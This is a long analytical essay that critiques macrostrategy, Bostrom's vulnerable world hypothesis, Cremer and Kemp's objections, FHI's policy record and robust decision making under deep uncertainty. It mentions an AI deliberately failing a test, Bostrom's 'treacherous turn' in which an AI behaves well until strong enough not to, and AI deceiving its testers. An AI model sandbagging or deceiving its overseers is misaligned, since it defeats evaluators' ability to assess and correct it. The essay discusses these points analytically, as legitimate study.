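He lists many of the drawbacks himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and even free people might become bland and guarded if they knew everything was recorded. A world government could become remote and rigid. If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no rival state left as an example of a different way to live.

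### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp think macrostrategists take too little account of response risk, the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to strengthen their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions became the basis of a vast surveillance network. Nuclear weapons gave the American president alone the power to order the deaths of tens of millions. The threat of nuclear war also justified a great expansion of official secrecy.

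Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is suggestive, but governments that rely heavily on such powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. Their other evidence is that mass surveillance has not been shown to do much to prevent terrorism in the United States. That is a good reason to distrust officials' promises about surveillance, though collecting phone records is a much weaker measure than making everyone wear a camera.

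Cremer and Kemp go too far when they call worldwide surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", since he declines to say whether the world should adopt it. But they are right that it would watch the wrong people for some of the dangers he describes. They think the most likely creators of catastrophic technology are armies, large technology companies and powerful states, which would also control the cameras. Bostrom concedes part of this, noting that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda, so better control at home could make war between states more likely. A measure that protects the world from lone terrorists might therefore increase the risk of a worse catastrophe.

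Cremer and Kemp also mention a 2002 paper in which Bostrom defended pre-emptive action against a country that insists on developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere. The principle sounds reasonable if the country's intentions are known, but any rule that permits such attacks has to allow for governments that are mistaken or lying. In 2003, for example, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

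Timing is the most difficult part of the disagreement. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger soon explaining how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might have only days or hours to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

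As safeguards, Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. This might restrain a dishonest police chief, but it would be less useful against a ruler who had already taken control of those bodies. Bostrom says the chances of success need further study. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That may be true, but any government that wanted such a system could make the same argument.

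### Slowing one technology and speeding another

Differential technological development, the policy of getting protective technologies before dangerous ones, sounds much milder. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive two years before the defence against it, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in each month between. The total risk is about 21 per cent. Delaying the technology or bringing forward the defence by three months cuts it to 19 per cent.

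The advice names people who could follow it: researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators. Bostrom tells them not to work on biological weapons or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear bombs easier to produce. He favours better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A scientist may object that somebody else will make the dangerous discovery anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work doesn't even make a discovery happen sooner is wasting time and money, and should stop for that reason.

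Governments have tried several ways of slowing or containing technology, and Bostrom's notes describe how some of them fared.

| Measure | What it does or did | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the start | Binds one country and covers one technology |
| US Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Lets defence agencies block a patent and order secrecy | Does not cover inventors who never seek a patent |
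| US efforts against strong encryption, 1970s and 1980s | Tried to stop people publishing and using it | Failed |
| Scientists' restraint over bird flu research | Tried to keep risky results unpublished | The dispute drew attention to the results |
| US vetting of laboratory staff | Checks people who handle dangerous pathogens | Offenders can go to laxer countries |

Secrecy has a mixed record. It has worked best where a government also controlled a scarce material, such as enriched uranium, which is hard to make. It has worked less well for encryption programs, which anyone with a computer can copy.

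Choosing what to slow is also difficult. In 1980, David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, it is hard to change. Many technologies are both dangerous and protective. Bostrom advises people to think twice before improving machines that synthesise DNA, but biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines. Training AI systems with human ratings makes them better behaved but also more useful, which attracts money for building stronger ones. The principle gives clear advice about air filters and bioweapons, but much less clear advice about the technologies in between, which include most of AI.

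Cremer and Kemp doubt that this is more feasible than a ban. Their doubt is most convincing about slowing things down, because a government that can't enforce a ban will often struggle to enforce a delay too.

### Technological determinism

Cremer and Kemp suspect that macrostrategists neglect bans because they are technological determinists, who think technology develops along a path people cannot change. The technological completion conjecture gives this suspicion some support. Cremer and Kemp also describe a subtler view, that military and economic competition will almost certainly produce any technology that offers a large strategic advantage.

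Bostrom's position is less deterministic than his critics suggest, since differential development assumes that people can change when technologies arrive. This concession matters a great deal to a government, since a fifty-year delay would satisfy most voters. But someone who believes a technology is inevitable will probably put less effort into stopping it, so Cremer and Kemp are right to ask for evidence of inevitability.

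Their main counterexample, the 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification, is a weaker precedent than it looks. It bans hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, but expressly allows peaceful ones, such as the cloud seeding that several countries, including China, still use to produce rain. Increasing rainfall over enemy territory was also never a very effective weapon, so governments gave up little by renouncing it. The treaty is therefore little evidence against the claim that states will build whatever gives them a large advantage.

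Other agreements provide better evidence. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though industry used them widely. But manufacturers had substitutes, and nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapon, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme. These cases suggest that countries can restrain a technology when they can do without it and can tell whether others are cheating.

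Cremer and Kemp also use history to question whether the best technology always wins. Early in the industrial revolution, they say, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners preferred steam because they could put the engines in cities, where there were many poor people to employ. This shows that social conditions influence which machine spreads, but not that anyone could have kept the steam engine from spreading.

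### Whether anyone could slow AI

In 2021, Cremer and Kemp complained that the field had too quickly dismissed the idea of slowing AI. They pointed out that Ord did not recommend moratoria, transparency rules or surveys of what citizens wanted.

Five years later, the idea has powerful supporters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026. According to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report of December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Under the plan, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

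This supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint, because an option that company heads now advocate deserved more study in 2021. A policy's feasibility depends partly on what companies, voters and officials want, which can change within a few years. Assuming that a policy is impossible can also help to make it so, because researchers who think nobody will ever slow AI will not draft the rules or invent the inspections that slowing it would need.

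But nobody yet knows whether Amodei's proposal will become law or whether other countries would follow. Axios also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation would end up serving the companies it was supposed to restrain. A leading company does have an interest in rules that its smaller rivals would find expensive. The 90-day wait is also closer to differential development than to the bans that Cremer and Kemp wanted people to consider, because it slows the most capable systems and gives testers time to catch up. And support in 2026 does not prove that a slowdown was achievable in 2021, before ChatGPT had made most politicians pay attention to AI.

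### What FHI did about policy

FHI's defenders can point to much practical work. Sandberg writes that the Oxford school that first funded the institute expected researchers to answer "so what?" Eight people from FHI presented to the British parliament, and Bostrom addressed the United Nations in 2015. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. During the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments. Junior researchers also worked inside government on technology policy.

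In 2021, FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks. The same year, Ord proposed that the British government manage risk through "three lines of defence", a scheme familiar in business that separates the people who handle a risk from those who oversee them and from independent auditors. FHI's biologists contributed to meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention and studied how investigators could trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Tracing would be especially useful because the convention has no inspectors to check that countries obey it.

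FHI researchers also proposed a "windfall clause", a way to share the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them all to private owners. Such proposals have an identifiable audience, and people can check whether anyone adopted them. The complaint that macrostrategists name no one who could act therefore does not apply to much of FHI's output. Sandberg's evidence of success is weaker. He reports that a minister mentioned *Future Proof* favourably and that the prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, but neither shows that the government did anything differently.

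*Public policy and superintelligent AI* falls between these specific proposals and the grand schemes. In it, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask which considerations should count for more in AI policy than they do elsewhere, and deliberately avoid recommending finished policies. They group these considerations under efficiency, allocation, population and process. An earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, addresses them to states, AI companies, investors and non-governmental organisations.

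They call their method a "vector field", a mathematical term for a set of arrows, one at each point of a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move in response to superintelligent AI. For example, suppose AI made society vastly richer while eliminating most jobs. A person who favours low taxes and a person who favours high ones might both have reason to support more redistribution than before, though they would still disagree about the right amount. People with different values can therefore use the same advice, which partly answers the charge that macrostrategists impose their own morality.

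A recommendation that gives only a direction does not show how far to go, and two considerations can point in opposite directions. The hope of curing diseases favours developing AI quickly, while the danger of losing control favours delay, and a government needs to know which is stronger. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary, finds the original paper's purpose unclear and complains that nobody can tell how many of the important considerations the paper includes. A series of small political improvements may also lead away from a much better arrangement that would require a larger change.

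Defenders can reply that no single paper has to do everything. An economist can show that a carbon tax would reduce emissions without drafting the tax code. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who established FHI's AI governance programme in 2017, divides the work similarly. In slides from a talk, Dafoe (2019) describes policy as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022) defines the field broadly, to include norms and institutions as well as the policy and research meant to make AI go well.

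Dividing the labour makes sense when specialists can carry out a theorist's idea without changing what makes it attractive. A carbon tax remains useful if parliament sets it a little too low. The case for preventive policing, however, depends on whether officials would abuse it. If specialists found that no safeguard could survive a determined ruler, they would have refuted the recommendation. Macrostrategists therefore need to consult people who know how police forces, ministries and treaties work before settling on their advice.

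### FHI's own institution

FHI had serious trouble with Oxford, the university it belonged to. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it. From 2020, the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and much of a £13.3 million grant remained unspent. The AI governance team, by then the largest at FHI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

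Sandberg blames the university's slow procedures but also admits mistakes. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Its staff badly misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take a message. They also kept their informal structure for too long as the institute grew.

FHI's failure to manage its relations with a philosophy faculty is not a good reason to dismiss its advice on global governance. Whether a technology is dangerous does not depend on how well its critics get on with administrators, and many good scientists are poor politicians. Sandberg is also telling one side of a quarrel. The episode does illustrate the complaint about institutions, since FHI had money and willing researchers and still could not carry out its plans. It also supports leaving some of the work to specialists.

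### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp propose making the choice of risks democratic. They define democracy as many people who think in different ways having equal power, discussing a question and then combining their preferences, for example by voting. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies, which would then go to a larger number of citizens for approval. They argue that decisions about humanity's future belong to everyone, that varied groups judge better, and that voters will block extreme measures.

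To support the claim about voters, Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and are less likely to go to war. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping new policies. Cremer and Kemp also think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a future in space, and they are surely right about that.

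Frightened voters are less reliable. The United States Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which Cremer and Kemp cite as a dangerous response. If Bostrom is right about what people would support after a few cities were destroyed, an assembly held that week might approve his freedom tags. Cremer and Kemp could answer that a rushed vote is not deliberation, which is a good reason to deliberate before an emergency.

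Public caution can also increase danger. Cremer and Kemp note the common complaint that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power, and they take that fear as a sign that the public cares about catastrophe. But coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so a country that rejects reactors and burns coal instead has not made itself safer.

Some dangers are hard to discuss in public because explaining them could spread dangerous information. An assembly of citizens would face this problem, as Szilard does in the easy-nukes story. But officials who act on secret information escape scrutiny, as opponents of nuclear secrecy have long complained. A small group of citizens with security clearance could examine the secret evidence, but everyone else would have to trust them.

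The proposal for a citizens' assembly also faces the questions that critics put to macrostrategists about who would carry out their recommendations. Someone has to convene the assembly, choose its experts and act on its conclusions. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. No institution could hold a binding assembly for the whole world, and a decision in France would not restrain a laboratory in another country.

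Even so, citizens are well placed to decide how much privacy they would give up for protection, or how long they would wait for the benefits of AI. Neither question has a technical answer, and the people who would live with the result have the best claim to decide. But they would need to know how large the danger was. An assembly that accepted cameras in every home to avert a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might well refuse them if the chance were one in a million, and its expert advisers could not say which figure was closer to the truth.

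## The defence from decisions under deep uncertainty

A citizens' assembly that cannot find out how likely a danger is still has to decide what to do about it. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty: people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Defenders of macrostrategy argue that many decisions about humanity's future are like this, and that people who refuse to think about the future will still affect it. Their case has four premises:

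1. Some choices with lasting effects cannot be postponed.
2. Good data about those effects will come too late to guide the choice.
3. Every option, including doing nothing, rests on some view of the future.
4. It is better to state such a view openly, so that people can criticise it, than to leave it unstated.

Defenders of macrostrategy conclude that somebody should make explicit conjectures about the long-term future, even if they can't be tested. Bostrom relied on the argument's third premise when he replied to Crow and Sarewitz that a society that learns from experience is still predicting that old lessons will apply. Ord relied on the fourth when he estimated the probabilities of the risks he discussed.

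### Testing the premises

Some choices cannot wait. London needs flood defences along the Thames that will last until 2100, and it cannot put off building them until climate models can show how high they should be. Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, treats this as a typical case of deep uncertainty. The city may flood if the defences are too low, and building them too high wastes taxpayers' money.

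But people can often divide a large choice into smaller ones. The plan for the Thames sets out measures in stages, and officials review them as the sea rises, so nobody had to settle the defences of 2090 all at once. Macrostrategists who call a decision urgent should therefore name it and explain what people would lose by taking it later or in parts. Bostrom suggested only that humanity might be close to a "pivot point of history".

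Data on whether a technology causes extinction would come too late, but data on the steps towards extinction may come sooner. In 2014 nobody could check whether an AI would fail a test on purpose, but by 2025 testers had seen one do it. The first two premises are also in tension. The choice must be too urgent to wait for data, but must leave macrostrategists enough time to do their research. A government with a week to respond to a new pathogen cannot use a three-year research programme.

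The third premise is true in the sense that the results of every option depend on the future, but some options require much less foresight than others. A family can buy a smoke alarm without predicting when or how a fire will start, whereas a government that builds worldwide surveillance to stop an unknown weapon needs strong beliefs about what people will invent. Someone who refuses to spy on innocent people because they have a right to privacy may not rely on a forecast at all.

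Stating a conjecture openly lets other people find its mistakes, but it can also give a guess too much influence. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, the hosts asked Thorstad why he often declines to speculate about the future. He answered that a forecast combines some truth, the biases of the forecaster's community, and random noise that grows with the difficulty of the question. When a forecast contains little truth, listeners should hardly change their minds, but he expects they would change them too much. He does criticise other people's forecasts when they have made a detailed academic case for them.

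Unstated judgement can also work very well when people have had enough practice. A baseball player who has practised on thousands of balls catches a high one by running so that it seems to approach in a straight line, and would probably do worse by calculating where it will land. Officials have had no such practice with the next thousand years, so their hunches are unlikely to be better than a published conjecture, and are harder to correct. It is therefore better to publish conjectures about the long-term future, as long as researchers make clear how weak their evidence is.

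If the premises hold for some decision, somebody should think about its long-term effects. It does not follow that macrostrategists are good at this, or that their research is worth its cost.

### What research is worth

Economists value research by its effect on decisions. In the simplest case,

value of research = (chance that it changes the decision × gain if it does) − cost.

Suppose a foundation is about to fund a large project, and a $2 million study has a 10 per cent chance of persuading it to switch to another project that would do $50 million more good. The study's expected net value is 0.1 × $50 million − $2 million = $3 million. If the chance of a switch is only 3 per cent, the expected benefit is $1.5 million, which is $500,000 less than the study costs. If the foundation would fund the same project whatever the study found, the study has no value for this decision.

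Macrostrategy looks like an excellent investment by this formula. A crucial consideration overturns a whole plan, so finding one could bring an enormous gain. Bostrom says the search for missing considerations is why he does his work.

But the formula assumes that every change of mind is an improvement. Let *p* be the chance that the study changes the decision, *q* the chance that the change is for the better, *G* the gain from a good switch and *c* the cost of the study. If a bad switch loses as much as a good one gains, the study is worth

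*p*(2*q* − 1)*G* − *c*.

With the same figures as before, the study yields a net gain of $3 million if every switch is an improvement, and nothing if 70 per cent are. If half are, the foundation loses the $2 million it paid for the study. If 40 per cent are, it loses $3 million.

A defender could point out that rational people don't have to act on a study they distrust. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideally rational person's decision. But his proof assumes that the person knows how much each possible finding should change her beliefs, and in macrostrategy people often don't know this. A donor who acted on each step of the nanotechnology ladder would have changed sides five times.

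Some research easily passes this test. Astronomers who predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth can publish its orbit for other observatories to check, so a government that changes its plans in response is very probably changing them for the better. Research on whether economic growth will be good for the next million years is at the other extreme, because no observation in our lifetimes would show that we had changed our minds for the worse.

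*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) adds that gathering evidence is itself an action with unknown long-term effects. People who are clueless about the effects of everything else therefore cannot avoid the problem by doing more research first. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks distant effects determine what is best. Other people can reasonably treat most desk research as harmless and worry about particular exceptions, such as a study that shows how to make a virus more dangerous.

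### How planners handle deep uncertainty

Policy analysts have developed their own methods for making decisions without reliable forecasts. One of the best known is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, around the year 2000. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. (This Popper is the economist Steven Popper, not the philosopher.) Instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. The process has four steps:

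1. Officials and other people with a stake in the decision agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to see how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.
4. The participants weigh the trade-offs and revise the plans, then repeat the process until they settle on one.

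In 2007, RAND used this method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, review a plan that had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that costs, including the cost of water shortages, were at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The failures depended on three things happening together: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, at least 3 per cent less of it soaking into the ground, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected.

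The agency could do much better without knowing which future would happen. A plan that took the same first steps, but checked supply and demand every five years and acted whenever the gap passed a set limit, failed in only about 30 futures. Recycling more water and storing more from wet years cut that to 25, and the agency chose this version. Lempert and colleagues report that it won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

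Their other example is good evidence for stating assumptions openly. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress compensated the uninsured at almost any level above zero. Nobody could predict what a future Congress would do, but stating the assumption let people see how much the estimates depended on it.

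### Expected value and regret

Analysts who use robust decision making often compare plans by their regret. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, a planner picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies the rule to three sea walls, using invented costs in billions of pounds that include flood damage.

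| Wall | Cost if the sea rises a little | Cost if it rises a lot | Expected cost at a 5% chance of a large rise | Expected cost at a 50% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 21 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15 |
| Low, but easy to raise | 2.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5 |

A planner who minimises expected cost should build the low wall if the chance of a large rise in sea level is below about 10 per cent, the high wall if it is above about 64 per cent, and the raisable wall in between. The minimax regret rule also favours the raisable wall, and it uses no probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that robust decision making aims at better decisions, not better predictions. In this example, two engineers who put the chance of a large rise at 15 and 60 per cent can agree to build the raisable wall without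 agreeing on the probability.

However, because minimax regret ignores probabilities, the city would still choose the raisable wall if the chance of a large rise were one in a million, and would waste £1.5 billion.

Adding an option can also make the rule give strange results. Suppose a contractor offers to build a wall for £1 billion if the sea rises a lot and £30 billion if it doesn't. This offer is the worst option under the rule, with a possible regret of 29. But it lowers the best cost for a large rise from 6 to 1, which increases the raisable wall's largest regret from 2 to 7, while the high wall's stays at 5. Under the rule, the planner should now build the high wall instead of the raisable one because of an offer she will reject.

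Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, think this kind of dependence on the available options is a good reason not to rely on regret. They also point out that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect would make the Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, every policy would have zero regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

### Policies that are good enough

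Mogensen and Thorstad examine a related rule called robust satisficing, which favours the policy that is good enough across the widest range of futures or probability estimates. Their main illustration is a study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger set. Using both policies was best if severe climate damage was at least moderately likely, and if it was also at least moderately likely that people learn about new technologies by adopting them or that the technologies get cheaper as their use spreads.

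Measuring the "widest range" by counting futures seems to bring back the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. When RAND reported that the water plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, it gave each future the same weight. If the analysts had included 200 more futures with plenty of rain, the failure rate would have fallen from 60 to 30 per cent with no change in the climate. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply that works for some sets of probability estimates. If none of the estimates is uniquely correct, weighting them does not mean giving each a probability of being correct. They concede that this reply is much less convincing for futures, since exactly one of them will happen.

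Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why planners should prefer a policy that is good enough in many cases to one that is best in many cases. They compare the choice to a vote in a committee where each member represents one reasonable set of probabilities. Suppose 40 members prefer a carbon tax alone and 60 prefer a tax with subsidies. If the ballot includes two versions of the combined policy, the 60 may split evenly, and the tax alone wins with 40 votes against 30 and 30. If members can instead vote for every policy they find acceptable, both combined versions can get all 60 votes. This works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed standard, such as a certain national income per person, rather than having low regret. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that some other voting method might be better still.

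The most important gap is the lack of evidence about how policies chosen this way turn out over centuries. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that if people knew which decision methods worked over such periods, they "would not be so deeply uncertain". The appeal of robust satisficing for long-term policy therefore has to come mostly from intuitions about what is reasonable. A critic who rejects macrostrategy as armchair reasoning but recommends robust satisficing for the far future is also relying on armchair reasoning.

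### When to leave the distant future out

In "Heuristics for clueless agents", Thorstad and Mogensen consider how much thought people should give to the distant future before acting. They think someone with a billion dollars to donate should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of how long-term projects would affect the future. Someone with $500 should leave the choice to a larger organisation, or rely on a simple model. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should ignore the distant future, even if it makes up most of what is at stake.

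One reason is that thinking takes time and money. A more surprising reason is that adding information can make predictions worse. In statistics, the average squared error of a model's predictions is

unavoidable error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much a model's answer would change if it were fitted to different data. Suppose a simple model has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, which adds 3² + 4 = 13 to the unavoidable error, while a more elaborate model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 25, which adds 1² + 25 = 26. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of a formula for predicting how many miles a car will last. Adding the driver's weight will probably make the predictions worse, because the formula will pick up accidental patterns in the data.

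Models of the distant future are especially prone to this problem. They need many variables and assumptions, such as the speed of future spacecraft, and nobody can check their predictions against results. Thorstad and Mogensen nevertheless think that large donors can "probably do better" by modelling the long-term effects of projects meant to have them. They do not demonstrate this, and their own argument gives some reason to doubt it.

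*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a forum post, raises the opposite worry by asking why rules of thumb that work on a small scale should also work for the far future. People can predict tennis results quite well by backing the player whose name they recognise, but researchers know this because they have seen who won. Neither simple rules nor complicated models have a record of success over thousands of years. Simple rules take less effort to use, which is reason enough to prefer them for everyday decisions like getting out of bed, but not for deciding how to spend a billion dollars.

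Thorstad has extended this work to institutions. He argues that robust decision making is a procedure for reaching decisions, not a theory of what makes a decision right. In the full paper, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, he says that a parent who acts out of love may do more good than one who calculates the expected value of every hug, even if expected value is the correct standard for judging the results. He adds that consultants often refuse to build a full probability model under deep uncertainty because they could not make it reliable.

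He thinks robust decision making suits institutions because they have staff, decide in groups, face high stakes and need to explain their decisions. A government that wants to restrict people's freedom, for example, can explain itself better by saying "the plan fails if these three things happen together" than by saying "experts feel that the risk is 10 per cent".

### Support for macrostrategy, or a replacement

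Macrostrategists, like robust planners, imagine many futures and ask how a sensible-looking plan could go wrong. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, is the kind of hidden failure that planners look for. Bostrom also wanted to find things that look good from many points of view, and listed international peace and cooperation among them.

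Macrostrategy usually lacks the rest of the procedure. The Californian analysts had an explicit model that turned assumptions about rain into costs, they worked with the agency and its customers, and their plan included signs to watch for and actions to take. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" has none of these, though Bostrom describes how the dangers it discusses vary with how hard it is to make a weapon. There are exceptions elsewhere in the field. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, its organisers had forecasters look for events that could happen by 2030 and should change their minds.

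Macrostrategists could borrow more of the method. To study preventive policing, they might compare a few policies, from screening DNA orders to putting cameras on everyone, while varying the number of would-be attackers, the ease of making a weapon and the chance that a government abuses its powers. Cameras would do best in some cases and cause a catastrophe in others. The results would show which facts matter most to the choice, though not which case is real.

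Robust decision making would not work for every question. Thorstad says it applies to problems that people understand well enough to model and analyse by computer. Water supply is such a problem, but the effect of superintelligence on the next million years probably isn't. The water agency could also correct a mistake after five years, which nobody can do after extinction.

Robust decision making does not replace the search for new ideas either. A computer can vary the rainfall in a model of California, but it cannot simulate an AI that deceives its testers unless someone has added one to the model. People have to think of such possibilities first, and macrostrategists are good at that. But for choosing a policy, testing each option in many futures is a better guide than one long chain of best guesses. Karnofsky similarly recommended sequence thinking for discovering ideas and cluster thinking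 for acting on them.

### Cold fusion and the cost of dismissing a warning

No one can include a possibility in a model if scientists are afraid to discuss it. The philosopher Huw Price, who founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, thinks this is a serious danger. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered.

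Price argues that warnings about new technologies will often come from mavericks, because the dangers are unfamiliar and the data are scarce. Scientists usually ignore mavericks, and in most fields this does limited harm because good ideas are eventually accepted. Doctors were slow to accept Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's finding that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but the two eventually won a Nobel Prize for it, although patients might have had better treatment sooner if doctors had listened. If the ignored warning is about a catastrophe, the delay could be disastrous. Price therefore thinks the harm from wrongly dismissing such a warning can far outweigh the effort of examining it.

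Price's main example is cold fusion, the idea that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can take place near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said in 1989 that they had seen this happen, but others failed to reproduce it. Price says the field then fell into a "reputation trap", in which anyone who takes the subject seriously loses their reputation too. He points out that failed experiments justify doubt but don't justify refusing to look at later ones.

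Thorstad's experience suggests that such traps exist. He told Pierson and Gibert that two journals had rejected a paper in which he criticised arguments that AI would seek power. One editor worried that publishing even a refutation would give the arguments legitimacy. Thorstad largely shares the editor's low opinion of this work. But if journals refuse to publish criticism of an idea, it becomes harder to find out whether the idea is wrong.

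Cold fusion also shows the risk of relying on an unproven possibility. In 2015, Price wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a working reactor. Price thought that fraud and measurement error were looking less likely, though he did not call the evidence conclusive. The next year, Rossi's American backers said they had spent more than three years trying to confirm his results without success. In 2019, a team funded by Google reported that it had run careful experiments and found no evidence of cold fusion. Cold fusion was reasonable to study, but a country that had closed its power stations in 2015 because it expected Rossi's reactor to replace them would have made a terrible mistake.

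Price concedes that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Whether they are worth examining depends on how rare the successes are. Suppose examining a warning costs $1 million and catching a real danger early saves $10 billion. If one warning in 1,000 is real, each examination is worth $10 million on average. If one in 100,000 is real, each is worth only $100,000, a tenth of its cost. Nobody knows the true proportion, but a quick, cheap first check can make the search worthwhile even when real dangers are very rare.

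### False alarms and competing dangers

False alarms do the most harm when people act on them. After an outbreak of swine flu at a US army base in 1976, the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine appears to have given a few hundred people Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Some scientists had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

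Speculative dangers may also draw attention away from better-established ones. Thorstad says that lobbying about existential risk from AI caused a backlash against AI regulation in general, leaving problems such as fraud and deepfake pornography without proper rules. This is his opinion, and although he mentions a California bill that failed, the evidence from that state is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in September 2024, but earlier that month he had signed laws against sexually explicit deepfakes.

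Paying attention to an unlikely danger can also help people prepare for a likelier one. Thorstad himself says that effective altruists were among the few groups warning about pandemics before COVID-19. Better vaccines and disease monitoring are useful whether the next outbreak kills a million people or threatens everyone. But money spent on superintelligence research cannot also be spent on bednets.

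### Studying a conjecture and acting on it

The defenders make a much stronger case for studying conjectures than for acting on them. The table suggests what each kind of response to a conjecture requires.

| Response | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Publish the conjecture | A clear argument and an honest account of its weaknesses |
| Pay for research on it | A real chance of changing a decision, and a way to recognise a change for the better |
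| Take a cheap, reversible precaution | Benefits in many possible futures |
| Take a costly or irreversible step | Good evidence about the danger, the remedy and how people could abuse it |

Testing whether AI systems deceive their developers requires only the second kind of support. Screening orders for synthetic DNA requires something close to the third. Worldwide surveillance requires the fourth, which the urn argument does not come close to providing.

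This evidence is still needed when the stakes are very large, because a drastic remedy can also do very large harm. Surveillance, for example, might prevent extinction but might also allow a permanent dictatorship. Multiplying the value of the future by a small probability gives a huge number for both outcomes, so a policymaker still has to know which probability is larger.

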